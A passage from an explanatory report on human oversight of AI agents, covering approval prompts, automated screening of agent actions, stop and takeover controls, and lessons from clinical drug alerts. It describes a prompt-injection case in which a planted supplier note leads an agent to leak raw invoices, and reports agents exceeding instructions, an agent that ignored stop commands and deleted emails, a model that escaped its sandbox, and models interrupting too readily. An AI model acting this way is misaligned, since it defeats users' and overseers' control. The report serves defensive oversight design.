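| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report without asking | Use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision and need not rise as the agent becomes more capable. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

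A user's ability to override the agent changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a user who finds an invented reference in the report can delete it, but at level 3 the user may have to ask the agent that made the mistake to remove it. Level 4 may in practice be close to level 5. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous poses much the same risk as one that needs none. They also worry about users who approve everything.

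Their argument for level 5 resembles de Winter's argument for automatic steering. When information is too complex for the user to understand, the user's intervention may make the result worse. They think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that developers might justify one in an environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

The framework describes what users can do but gives no evidence of how well they do it. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent gets new tools. Their suggested test starts with no help from a user and adds help until the agent succeeds often enough. The help it needed then determines its level. This could mislead an assessor, because an agent that runs without asking anyone,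 but gets things wrong until a person takes charge, would be rated at a low level of autonomy. It would still run without asking when in use. An assessor interested in override should test separately whether the user can stop or correct the agent while it is making a mistake.

### What doctors do with prescribing alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings in software that contains no agent. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The order is a discrete act that cannot be blended with anything else, and the doctor usually has time to read the warning, so these alerts resemble an agent's prompts more closely than a car's buzzer does. In every case, though, the alert concerns an action the doctor proposed, whereas an agent's prompt lets a person object to an action the software proposed.

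Doctors override most of these alerts in most places. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government health agency AHRQ, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. More recently, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. The rate was almost the same, 98.5%, for life-threatening reactions.

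Override rates are much lower in other studies. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that doctors in a Saudi sample of 46,212 alerts overrode between 22% and 29%, depending on the type of visit. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers painkiller alerts based on the patient's genes, the rate was about 37% overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. A typical override rate would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how people will treat an agent's warnings.

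A high override rate is also ambiguous. In the studies that AHRQ cites, between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors who did so followed the alert's advice but still prescribed the drug. Anyone who counts overrides of an agent's warnings should likewise record what the user did after each override.

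Alerts can work even when people override many of them. In Bell, Khimji and colleagues' *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), 58 of 69 studies found that alerts improved prescribing. The randomised trials, which were better designed, found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Only about one study in six measured patient outcomes.

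Better targeting of warnings seems to help more than making them louder would. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients, in which the one that used more of the patient's record gave 93% fewer alerts and was better at detecting real problems. This is consistent with the fact that when a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate system can give mostly false alarms. The finding probably carries over to software agents, since the same is true of any warning.

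#### When refusal becomes difficult

A hospital whose warnings are ignored can turn them into hard stops, a medical term that is looser than hard protection. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also includes alerts that the user can pass by taking significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist. A soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge it. Powers and colleagues report that hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but 11 studies reported unintended consequences, including delayed care.

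Penn Medicine, a university health system, describes the clearest example, a randomised trial it ran with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. Brian Strom and his colleagues wanted to stop doctors from prescribing the anti-clotting drug warfarin together with a common antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. They built a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals.

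In the trial, an alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. After about six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm.

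At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have led to about 26 successes. The nearly hard stop produced roughly 85 more, with one delayed treatment for every 21 extra successes. Whether that benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which can't be determined from these figures. The study also counted it as a success when a doctor gave up an order that the patient needed, so the worst errors raised the success rate.

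The trial is weak evidence about how hard stops compare with ordinary warnings, because the control group had a pharmacist instead of a simple alert. It is better evidence that a harder refusal can greatly change people's behaviour and block some correct decisions along with mistaken ones. The review board at first rejected the study because it thought the benefit was so obvious that a control group would be unethical.

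As with the blocked prescription, making an agent wait for approval is safe only if the delay does no harm. A designer who adds obstacles to approval should therefore count the good actions that people abandon or approve too late, and provide a faster way to approve urgent tasks.

### Arguments for and against transfer

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that research on automation applies to agents. They conclude that overseeing an agent weakens the user's ability to oversee it. Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. An agent's user has to follow a long plan, judge each step and spot the rare mistake, while the agent does the work that would keep those abilities in use.

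Software agents pose a risk that a lane-keeping motor does not, because the motor does not learn from drivers' past responses. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings and approvals. If tired users approve short, confident plans, training may favour such plans, which are then even easier to approve without thought. This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

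*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, draws the same parallel more briefly. It cites a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object, and warns that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. It also gives aviation as a somewhat encouraging example, because pilots train for the ways automation fails and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills.

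Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired person may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead someone who does.

Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Some of the evidence is developers' reports that reviewing an agent's work is dull, and one cited study measured brain activity in people writing essays rather than supervising an agent. The claim about lost skill had little support even for cars and aircraft. There is more direct evidence that people stop paying close attention to repeated approval prompts.

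The strongest argument against transfer is that a driver supervises a task with a known correct answer, and anyone can see when a car is leaving its lane. Mitchell's co-author Samir Passi makes part of this argument himself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also leaves it to decide how to pursue that goal, and that a small mistake can spread quickly through many connected systems. The user may not know what a correct step looks like. Testers can list the main faults in lane keeping and inject each one, but nobody can list every way an agent might misunderstand a request.

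Software also allows safeguards that cars lack. An agent can try a task on a copy of the data, a second program can check its work, and a colleague can review it the next morning. If these safeguards work well, how quickly a person notices an error may matter far less than it does on the road. Steering experiments that measure this speed would then be a poor guide to software agents.

This objection is persuasive against copying particular designs or reaction times, but less so against applying the findings about people. Someone who has seen an agent succeed repeatedly has the same reason to relax as a driver whose car has never failed, and frequent false warnings waste attention in both settings. These findings are a reasonable starting point for designing an agent, provided somebody then tests them on its users.

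No published experiment appears to compare an advisory warning with automatic blending in a software agent. The nearest comparison in ordinary software is Myers, Gojraty and colleagues' *A randomized-controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use* (2010). The trial assigned 59 doctors to software that made them correct risky abbreviations in their electronic notes, software that corrected the abbreviations automatically, or no alerts. But it measured changes in the doctors' handwritten notes, so it tested whether the software altered their habits, not whether they could overrule it.

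A more direct experiment could use a purchasing agent that sometimes orders too much. One group of users would get a warning about each unusually large order. For the other group, the software would cut the order to a limit and mark the change, and users could restore the original amount. Some of the large orders would have to be correct, so the experimenters could count both missed and wrong overrides in each group.

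## Warnings and approval prompts for software agents

A purchasing agent that is about to place an unusually large order can notify its user and carry on, or show an approval prompt and wait. The notice works like an advisory warning in a car, so the order goes through unless the user steps in, while the prompt holds the order until the user approves it.

Notices require attention from people who may have delegated the task so they wouldn't have to watch it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised agents operating websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions,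 which were shown side by side, and often missed actions.

A notice is safer if the agent waits before acting. An agent could announce an email and send it ten minutes later unless the user cancels it. The delay does not protect a user who is asleep, so it suits only actions whose consequences the user could tolerate.

As of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026).

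### Which actions need approval

A designer can decide which actions should trigger an approval prompt by considering whether somebody can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, what it costs, and how far it departs from what the agent normally does.

| Property | Little reason to ask | Strong reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Editing a document that has saved versions | Deleting the only copy |
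| Reach | Changing a private to-do list | Emailing every customer |
| Cost | Buying a £3 notebook | Signing a year's contract |
| Novelty | Paying the usual supplier the usual amount | Paying a new supplier |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions in much this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no review. Edits inside the project folder don't either, because developers can inspect them later through version control, which records each change. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and web requests, go to a program that checks them for dangers such as destroying data or changing shared systems.

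Users can also write rules in advance, but these may settle less than designers hope. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action, another left the review to a model, and the third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

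The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so users still had to make most decisions themselves. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Reviewing every action blocked 20 percentage points more of them, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. Users in the third group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

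The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more. Perhaps they had started judging a purchase by whether they minded it rather than whether they had asked for it.

### What the prompt must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

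Even an exact description of the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

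Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
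| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the prompt and the same number with the log.

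The best prompt quoted the user's restriction word for word and named the tool, file and recipient. It then stated the combined effect (in this case, that the attachment contained raw invoice rows) and let the reviewer open the evidence. Independent software recorded these facts, so the reviewer did not depend on the agent's account of its own work. This information was always correct in the experiment, but in a separate test the recording software detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. In real use, some prompts would therefore lack the fact that revealed the violation.

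Adding more text does not always help, because people may not read it. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

### Who answers, and what silence does

The person who set the task usually knows best what they meant, but they may not have the right to approve the agent's action. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name. That job might have belonged to a colleague. When an action affects shared data or somebody else's money, the approval prompt should go to the owner.

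Another agent is a poor substitute for that person because it receives a delegated instruction as though a user had written it, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks each task when it is delegated, while the software can still compare it with the user's request.

If nobody answers a prompt, the action should stay undone, but the agent can continue with work that does not depend on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent whose action is blocked receives the reason and looks for a safer method. Because the agent might try to get around the block, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where no user can respond, it ends the process.

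An unanswered request should also expire. A user who returns on Monday and approves a payment the agent proposed on Friday may not know that the account has since run low.

### Running the action that the person approved

An approval can go wrong after the user has clicked. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models held back refused actions and carried out approved ones. The models carried out no refused actions in 300 trials and completed the approved action in 293 of another 300.

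The software around the models was less dependable. In one test, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each of three models. It also made transfers that the user had cancelled, because it acted on the stored approval before processing the new message. CrewAI, a different framework, carried out none of the 672 refused actions, but it also failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause.

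Deng and colleagues also tested both approving and rejecting actions in 59 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool that links online services. In four, the action went ahead after the user chose "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer, and the fourth checked it but then recorded the rejected item as approved. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so 4 in 59 is a poor estimate of how common the fault is.

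A designer can prevent many of these errors by attaching each approval to one exact action, including its recipient, amount and file, as Hossain and colleagues do. If any of these changes, the software must ask again. It should also recheck any conditions just before acting. Testers need to try both the approve and refuse buttons and check the account or file itself, since the screen may show a refusal even though the action went ahead.

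### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

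Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, suggests that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the figure at more than 40% after 750 sessions. It adds that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

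These two trends are compatible because a user who reviews each action can refuse it at the prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. More interruptions may therefore mean that experienced users watch the agent's work as a whole, though they could also be giving it harder tasks. Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore just be people changing a setting they never wanted.

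*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies reviewers of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more of this code and commented on it less, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The paper calls this suggestive evidence of habituation. Better code from agents could explain some of the change. Approving finished code also differs from approving a command before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these two tasks separately, though developers who use agents now do both.

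#### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is catching harmful requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one harmful request on average.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through without reading. It also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. That comparison is weak evidence of inattention, because a user may send back a harmless plan to improve it, whereas a command usually needs only a yes or no.

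An override test with a planted fault is a better measure of attention. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The people who had seen 50 prompts by then may also have been the fastest workers, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

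Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative prompt. They knew their job was to review requests, and half of those requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers did not know what the study was measuring and saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Anthropic's test is closer to everyday use, and it resembles the driving experiments in which people reacted worst to the first failure of a machine that had always worked.

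### How much reviewing one person can do

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each. Reviewing them all takes about 67 minutes for every hour the agent works, so the reviewer falls further behind or starts to skim. If an approval prompt appears for only one action in ten, reviewing takes about 7 minutes per hour.

Better prompts can take longer to read. People needed 33.2 seconds for the most effective prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, the same workloads would take about 111 minutes and 11 minutes.

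Human review can be expensive even when the reviewer keeps up. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology executive's letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the language model's computation.

Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions improves safety only if the software picks the right ones to show them. Suppose reviewers refuse 40% of harmful actions when they see all 200 of an agent's actions, and 60% when they see only 20 and have time to think. Showing them 20 is safer only if those 20 include more than two thirds of the harmful actions. If the software chose the 20 at random, reviewers would stop 6% of the harmful actions on average.

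### Automated screening

Claude Code's auto mode screens actions with a language model in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. The second reasons more carefully about the actions the first flags. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action.

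Anthropic first tested this on its employees' work. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of harmful actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

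A false block usually does little damage, because the agent can try another way. But if one action in 1,000 were harmful, most blocks would be false, for the same reason that most warnings of rare dangers are false.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This supports an argument by Wang and colleagues that some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows and that even a perfect model could not always infer. They also argue that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding web pages and file contents from the screening model, since attackers often plant instructions there.

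Screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It missed 116, and the testers caught 6 of those. A distracted person asked to approve every action would therefore add almost nothing to the screening, although someone asked about only a few difficult cases might do better.

Yan's results are less favourable to automation. Automated review blocked roughly 54% of unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed all 18 actions. Those people faced far fewer prompts than a programmer does, and they were judging everyday matters such as purchases and messages. Automated review probably has its greatest advantage where prompts are frequent and technical.

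Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

A test of hidden malicious instructions shows even less about the benefit of screening, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. The success rate against Claude models was 0.09% with screening off, and none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode.

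In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

### Predicting approval is different from judging safety

Software could also learn what a particular user tends to approve and answer prompts for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts whether a user will let an assistant share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number, with a tool. They surveyed 205 people about imagined tasks. Their system combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people and predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

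Accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the user, and examples from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only when it was confident.

These figures measure agreement with the user, who may be wrong, so a perfect predictor would repeat all of the user's mistakes. Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and people believed it, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time.

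High accuracy can also be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. A program that always predicted "approve" for Claude Code's prompts would be right 97% of the time but never stop a harmful command. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, so their result does not show how well software could predict decisions about payments or deletions.

Prediction is still useful for matters of taste, such as whether a user minds an agent reading their calendar. For irreversible actions, a designer should use prediction at most to refuse automatically or to decide what to ask about first. A separate safety check or a person should decide whether to grant permission.

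### When a language model decides to step in

A language model can also monitor a person's work and decide when to send advice, a kind of advisory warning. There is some evidence that models do this too readily. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, compared four models with 25 people in the role of a teacher. The teacher read a student's reasoning about a brain teaser a little at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

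Models interrupted in 94% of cases and people in 74%. On average, models interrupted about 24% of the way through the student's reasoning, and people about 74%. Models were also more likely to give away the full solution. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

The student was a language model that would have solved only six of the 30 brain teasers alone, so many of the interruptions were justified. But on those six, models still interrupted 72% of the time, while people did so 37% of the time. Models that could first read the whole attempt and learn whether the answer was right never interrupted on these six, which suggests that the models that did interrupt had acted on too little evidence.

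Tutoring is very different from approving an agent's actions, and an early hint may be annoying but harmless. The experiment provides no evidence about whether a model would block too many commands. It is more relevant to a model that sends people notices while they work. The designer of such a model should count how often it interrupts someone who would have succeeded anyway.

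## Stopping, taking over from and undoing a software agent

Approval prompts and automated screening work before an agent acts. If a harmful action gets past them, the user has to stop the agent, take over its task and repair the damage. A driver can stop automatic steering and take over in one movement by forcing the wheel round, but the user of a software agent has to do these separately, and parts of the agent's work may continue after the model has stopped.

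### From the stop signal to a safe state

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers. It has misread a £200 invoice as £2,000 and sent the money, and it is now working through forty more invoices. It has also asked a second agent to email the suppliers, and set up a program on a rented server that updates the accounts every hour. The company's bookkeeper notices the £2,000 payment and wants everything to stop. Reaching a safe state takes seven steps:

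1. The bookkeeper sends a stop signal to the software that runs the agent.
2. That software refuses all new actions, so no further payments reach the bank.
3. It finishes or cancels any action already in progress.
4. It finds and stops work running elsewhere, here the second agent and the hourly program.
5. An administrator withdraws the agent's credentials, such as its passwords and access keys.
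6. The bookkeeper takes over the remaining invoices.
7. The bookkeeper reverses the agent's mistakes where possible and makes up for the others.

In the third step, the right choice depends on the action. The software can stop a batch of forty payments after any one of them. But recording a payment in the accounts takes two matching entries, so the software should complete both or neither.

If the agent has sent a payment request that the bank has not yet confirmed, a bookkeeper who assumes it failed and pays again may pay the supplier twice. The bookkeeper should check the bank's records, because the agent's log may not include the bank's reply. Many payment services also let software attach a unique reference to each request, so that repeating the request does not create a second payment.

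The fourth step is much easier if the software recorded each job when the agent started it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to inventory their agents and give each agent workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular adds that this identity should be separate from the identity of whoever launched the agent. If the paying agent logs in as the bookkeeper, withdrawing the agent's credentials also locks out the bookkeeper when they need to take over.

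Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it at once. Some services issue access tokens that other services accept until they expire, without checking whether they have been revoked. If a token lasts an hour, the program on the rented server could keep changing the accounts for most of an hour after the administrator revoked the agent's access. Sherlock recommends credentials that expire after a limited time, which shortens this delay and ends the access of forgotten agents.

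### A payment that has already gone

None of the first six steps brings back the £2,000. If the bank has only scheduled the payment, the bookkeeper can probably cancel it. An instant transfer usually arrives within seconds, and after that the bookkeeper can only ask the bank to request its return or ask the supplier to refund the extra £1,800.

A refund is compensation, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Unlike a rollback, it does not restore the previous state. The bank's records show two payments, the company is short of £1,800 until it is repaid, and repayment depends on the recipient's cooperation. An honest supplier will probably cooperate, but if a forged invoice led the agent to pay a criminal, the company may never recover the money. Correcting an email has the same limitation, because the recipient will still remember the first message.

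A designer can delay a payment, as with an email, so that a bookkeeper who notices an error in time can cancel it without anyone's help. The delay has to be in software that the agent cannot change.

Rollback also requires saving earlier versions in advance. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends backing up important files on disconnected drives that the agent cannot reach. An agent with permission to delete a folder may also be able to delete a backup stored beside it.

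### Typed stops and enforced stops

When a user types "stop" into the conversation, the model receives it as text, like any other message. It stops the agent only if the software delivers it while the agent is still working and the model interprets it correctly and complies. Even a model that tries to comply could apply "stop" only to the email it is handling, and a second agent working on a delegated task may never receive the message.

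In an enforced stop, software outside the model ends the agent's program or refuses its tool requests, whatever text the model produces. This is far more dependable, but it gives the agent no chance to tidy up. Operating systems often handle this by asking a program to close, then ending it by force if it is still running a few seconds later. An agent's designer could do the same, provided that the software blocks outside actions first. The model could then use the extra seconds to report what it had left unfinished, but could not send another payment.

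How reliably a stop can be enforced depends on how well the stop control is separated from the agent. An agent with administrator rights on its own computer might be able to disable the control or restart itself. IT Brew raises this concern in connection with OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that an internal model had got round its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broken into systems at the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Running the stop control on a different machine, under an account the agent cannot use, makes it harder for the agent to override a stop.

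#### What halted OpenClaw

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent shows the difference between telling an agent to stop and terminating it. The agent kept working on her inbox after she told it to stop. According to the AI Incident Database, it halted only when she terminated it from the Mac mini that hosted it.

The usual explanation is that the software lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation. That explains why the agent acted without asking, but not why it ignored her newer commands to stop. The software may have held those messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued. The published accounts do not establish which happened. Faster delivery would fix a delay, but only an enforced stop would work in both cases.

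These accounts all seem to rest on Yue's own posts, so they do not independently confirm one another. But she had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. PC Gamer quotes her description of watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox", which suggests that it deleted emails rather than only trying to.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had gained Yue's trust by working well on a test inbox for weeks. Drivers in simulators have likewise reacted later when a machine that had always worked failed for the first time. The test inbox may also have been too small to trigger the condensing step, so testing on it could not have exposed the fault.

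### Interruption and takeover in agent products

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 publicly available agent systems and distinguishes two ways of transferring control: interruption, which lets the user pause or stop the agent, and takeover, which lets the user do the work directly. In OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, the user could take control of the browser. In Cocoa, a research system, the user can take over single steps of a plan and leave the others to the agent.

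Some products have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly while it is on a sensitive site, such as a banking or email site. This lets the user take over quickly, but Feng and colleagues compare the requirement to making drivers keep their hands on the wheel of a self-steering car, since people can comply without paying attention.

Their survey describes what the interfaces offer but does not measure how well the controls work. They note that how useful an interruption is depends on whether the agent halts cleanly and what happens to the step in progress, but they do not say whether the agent should abort that step or finish it. Products have changed since 2025, so an assessor should try the current version's controls.

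Undo functions can have gaps that users do not expect. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code that let users return their code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The checkpoints covered edits that Claude made with its editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so rewinding would not restore a file that the agent had deleted with a shell command. Anthropic advised people to use version control as well.

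#### Resuming after a person has changed the work

After a takeover, the agent's record of the task is out of date. Suppose the bookkeeper pays three of the remaining invoices by hand and then restarts the agent. If it resumes from its saved plan, it will pay all three again. An agent editing a document might restore a paragraph that the person deliberately deleted, because its plan still includes it.

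A safer way to resume has four steps:

1. The software compares the current files, accounts and jobs with their state when the agent stopped.
2. It gives the agent a list of the person's changes and marks them as deliberate.
3. It cancels the approvals the person gave before the stop, since the facts behind them may have changed.
4. The agent proposes a new plan and waits for the person to start it.

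The last step differs from what some cars do. In the Delft simulator with traded control, the machine began taking back the steering once the driver had applied almost no torque for a second. This is reasonable when the car still needs steering, but an agent's user who has stopped typing may be checking a figure or talking to the bank. The agent should stay stopped until somebody tells it to continue, unless waiting would do harm.

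### Corrections that persist

Users often want to correct an agent without halting it. A correction typed into the conversation can lose its effect as the conversation grows, and it can disappear when the software condenses the conversation. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose keeping corrections in a separate list that the software places at the start of every prompt.

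The person enters a correction through a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The form uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that normally lets language models call outside tools. There are three kinds of correction:

| Kind | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robot 2's battery is nearly flat, so give it no more jobs | When the person cancels it or the job it concerns is complete |
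| Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so treat it as most urgent | When the job is complete or the person cancels it |
| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | After a set number of planning steps, or at the end of the mission |

If corrections conflict, constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. Within each kind, a newer correction replaces an older one about the same robot or task. The software rejects a form with a missing or impossible value before it reaches the model. The model can read the list but not change it. A list like this would have preserved Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, because the software would have added it to every prompt.

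In one passage, constraints remain until the person lifts them, but the published algorithm also deletes them when the job is complete. A designer would need to decide which rule to follow, because the reason for a constraint, such as a flat battery, can outlast the job.

A more basic limit is that the model can still ignore the list. Tran and colleagues call the method tamper-resistant, which fairly describes the records, but a model given the correction "give Robot 2 no more jobs" can still give it one. The software that sends jobs to the robots could enforce a rule this definite by refusing any job for Robot 2. The list is more useful for corrections that need judgement, such as keeping the robots spread out.

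#### The robot simulations

Tran and colleagues tested the method with nine language models, each assigning tasks to between two and six simulated robots. Each of the eight scenarios contained a likely planning mistake, such as sending a robot to a task in a sealed room. Every model ran each scenario five times with the corrections and five times without.

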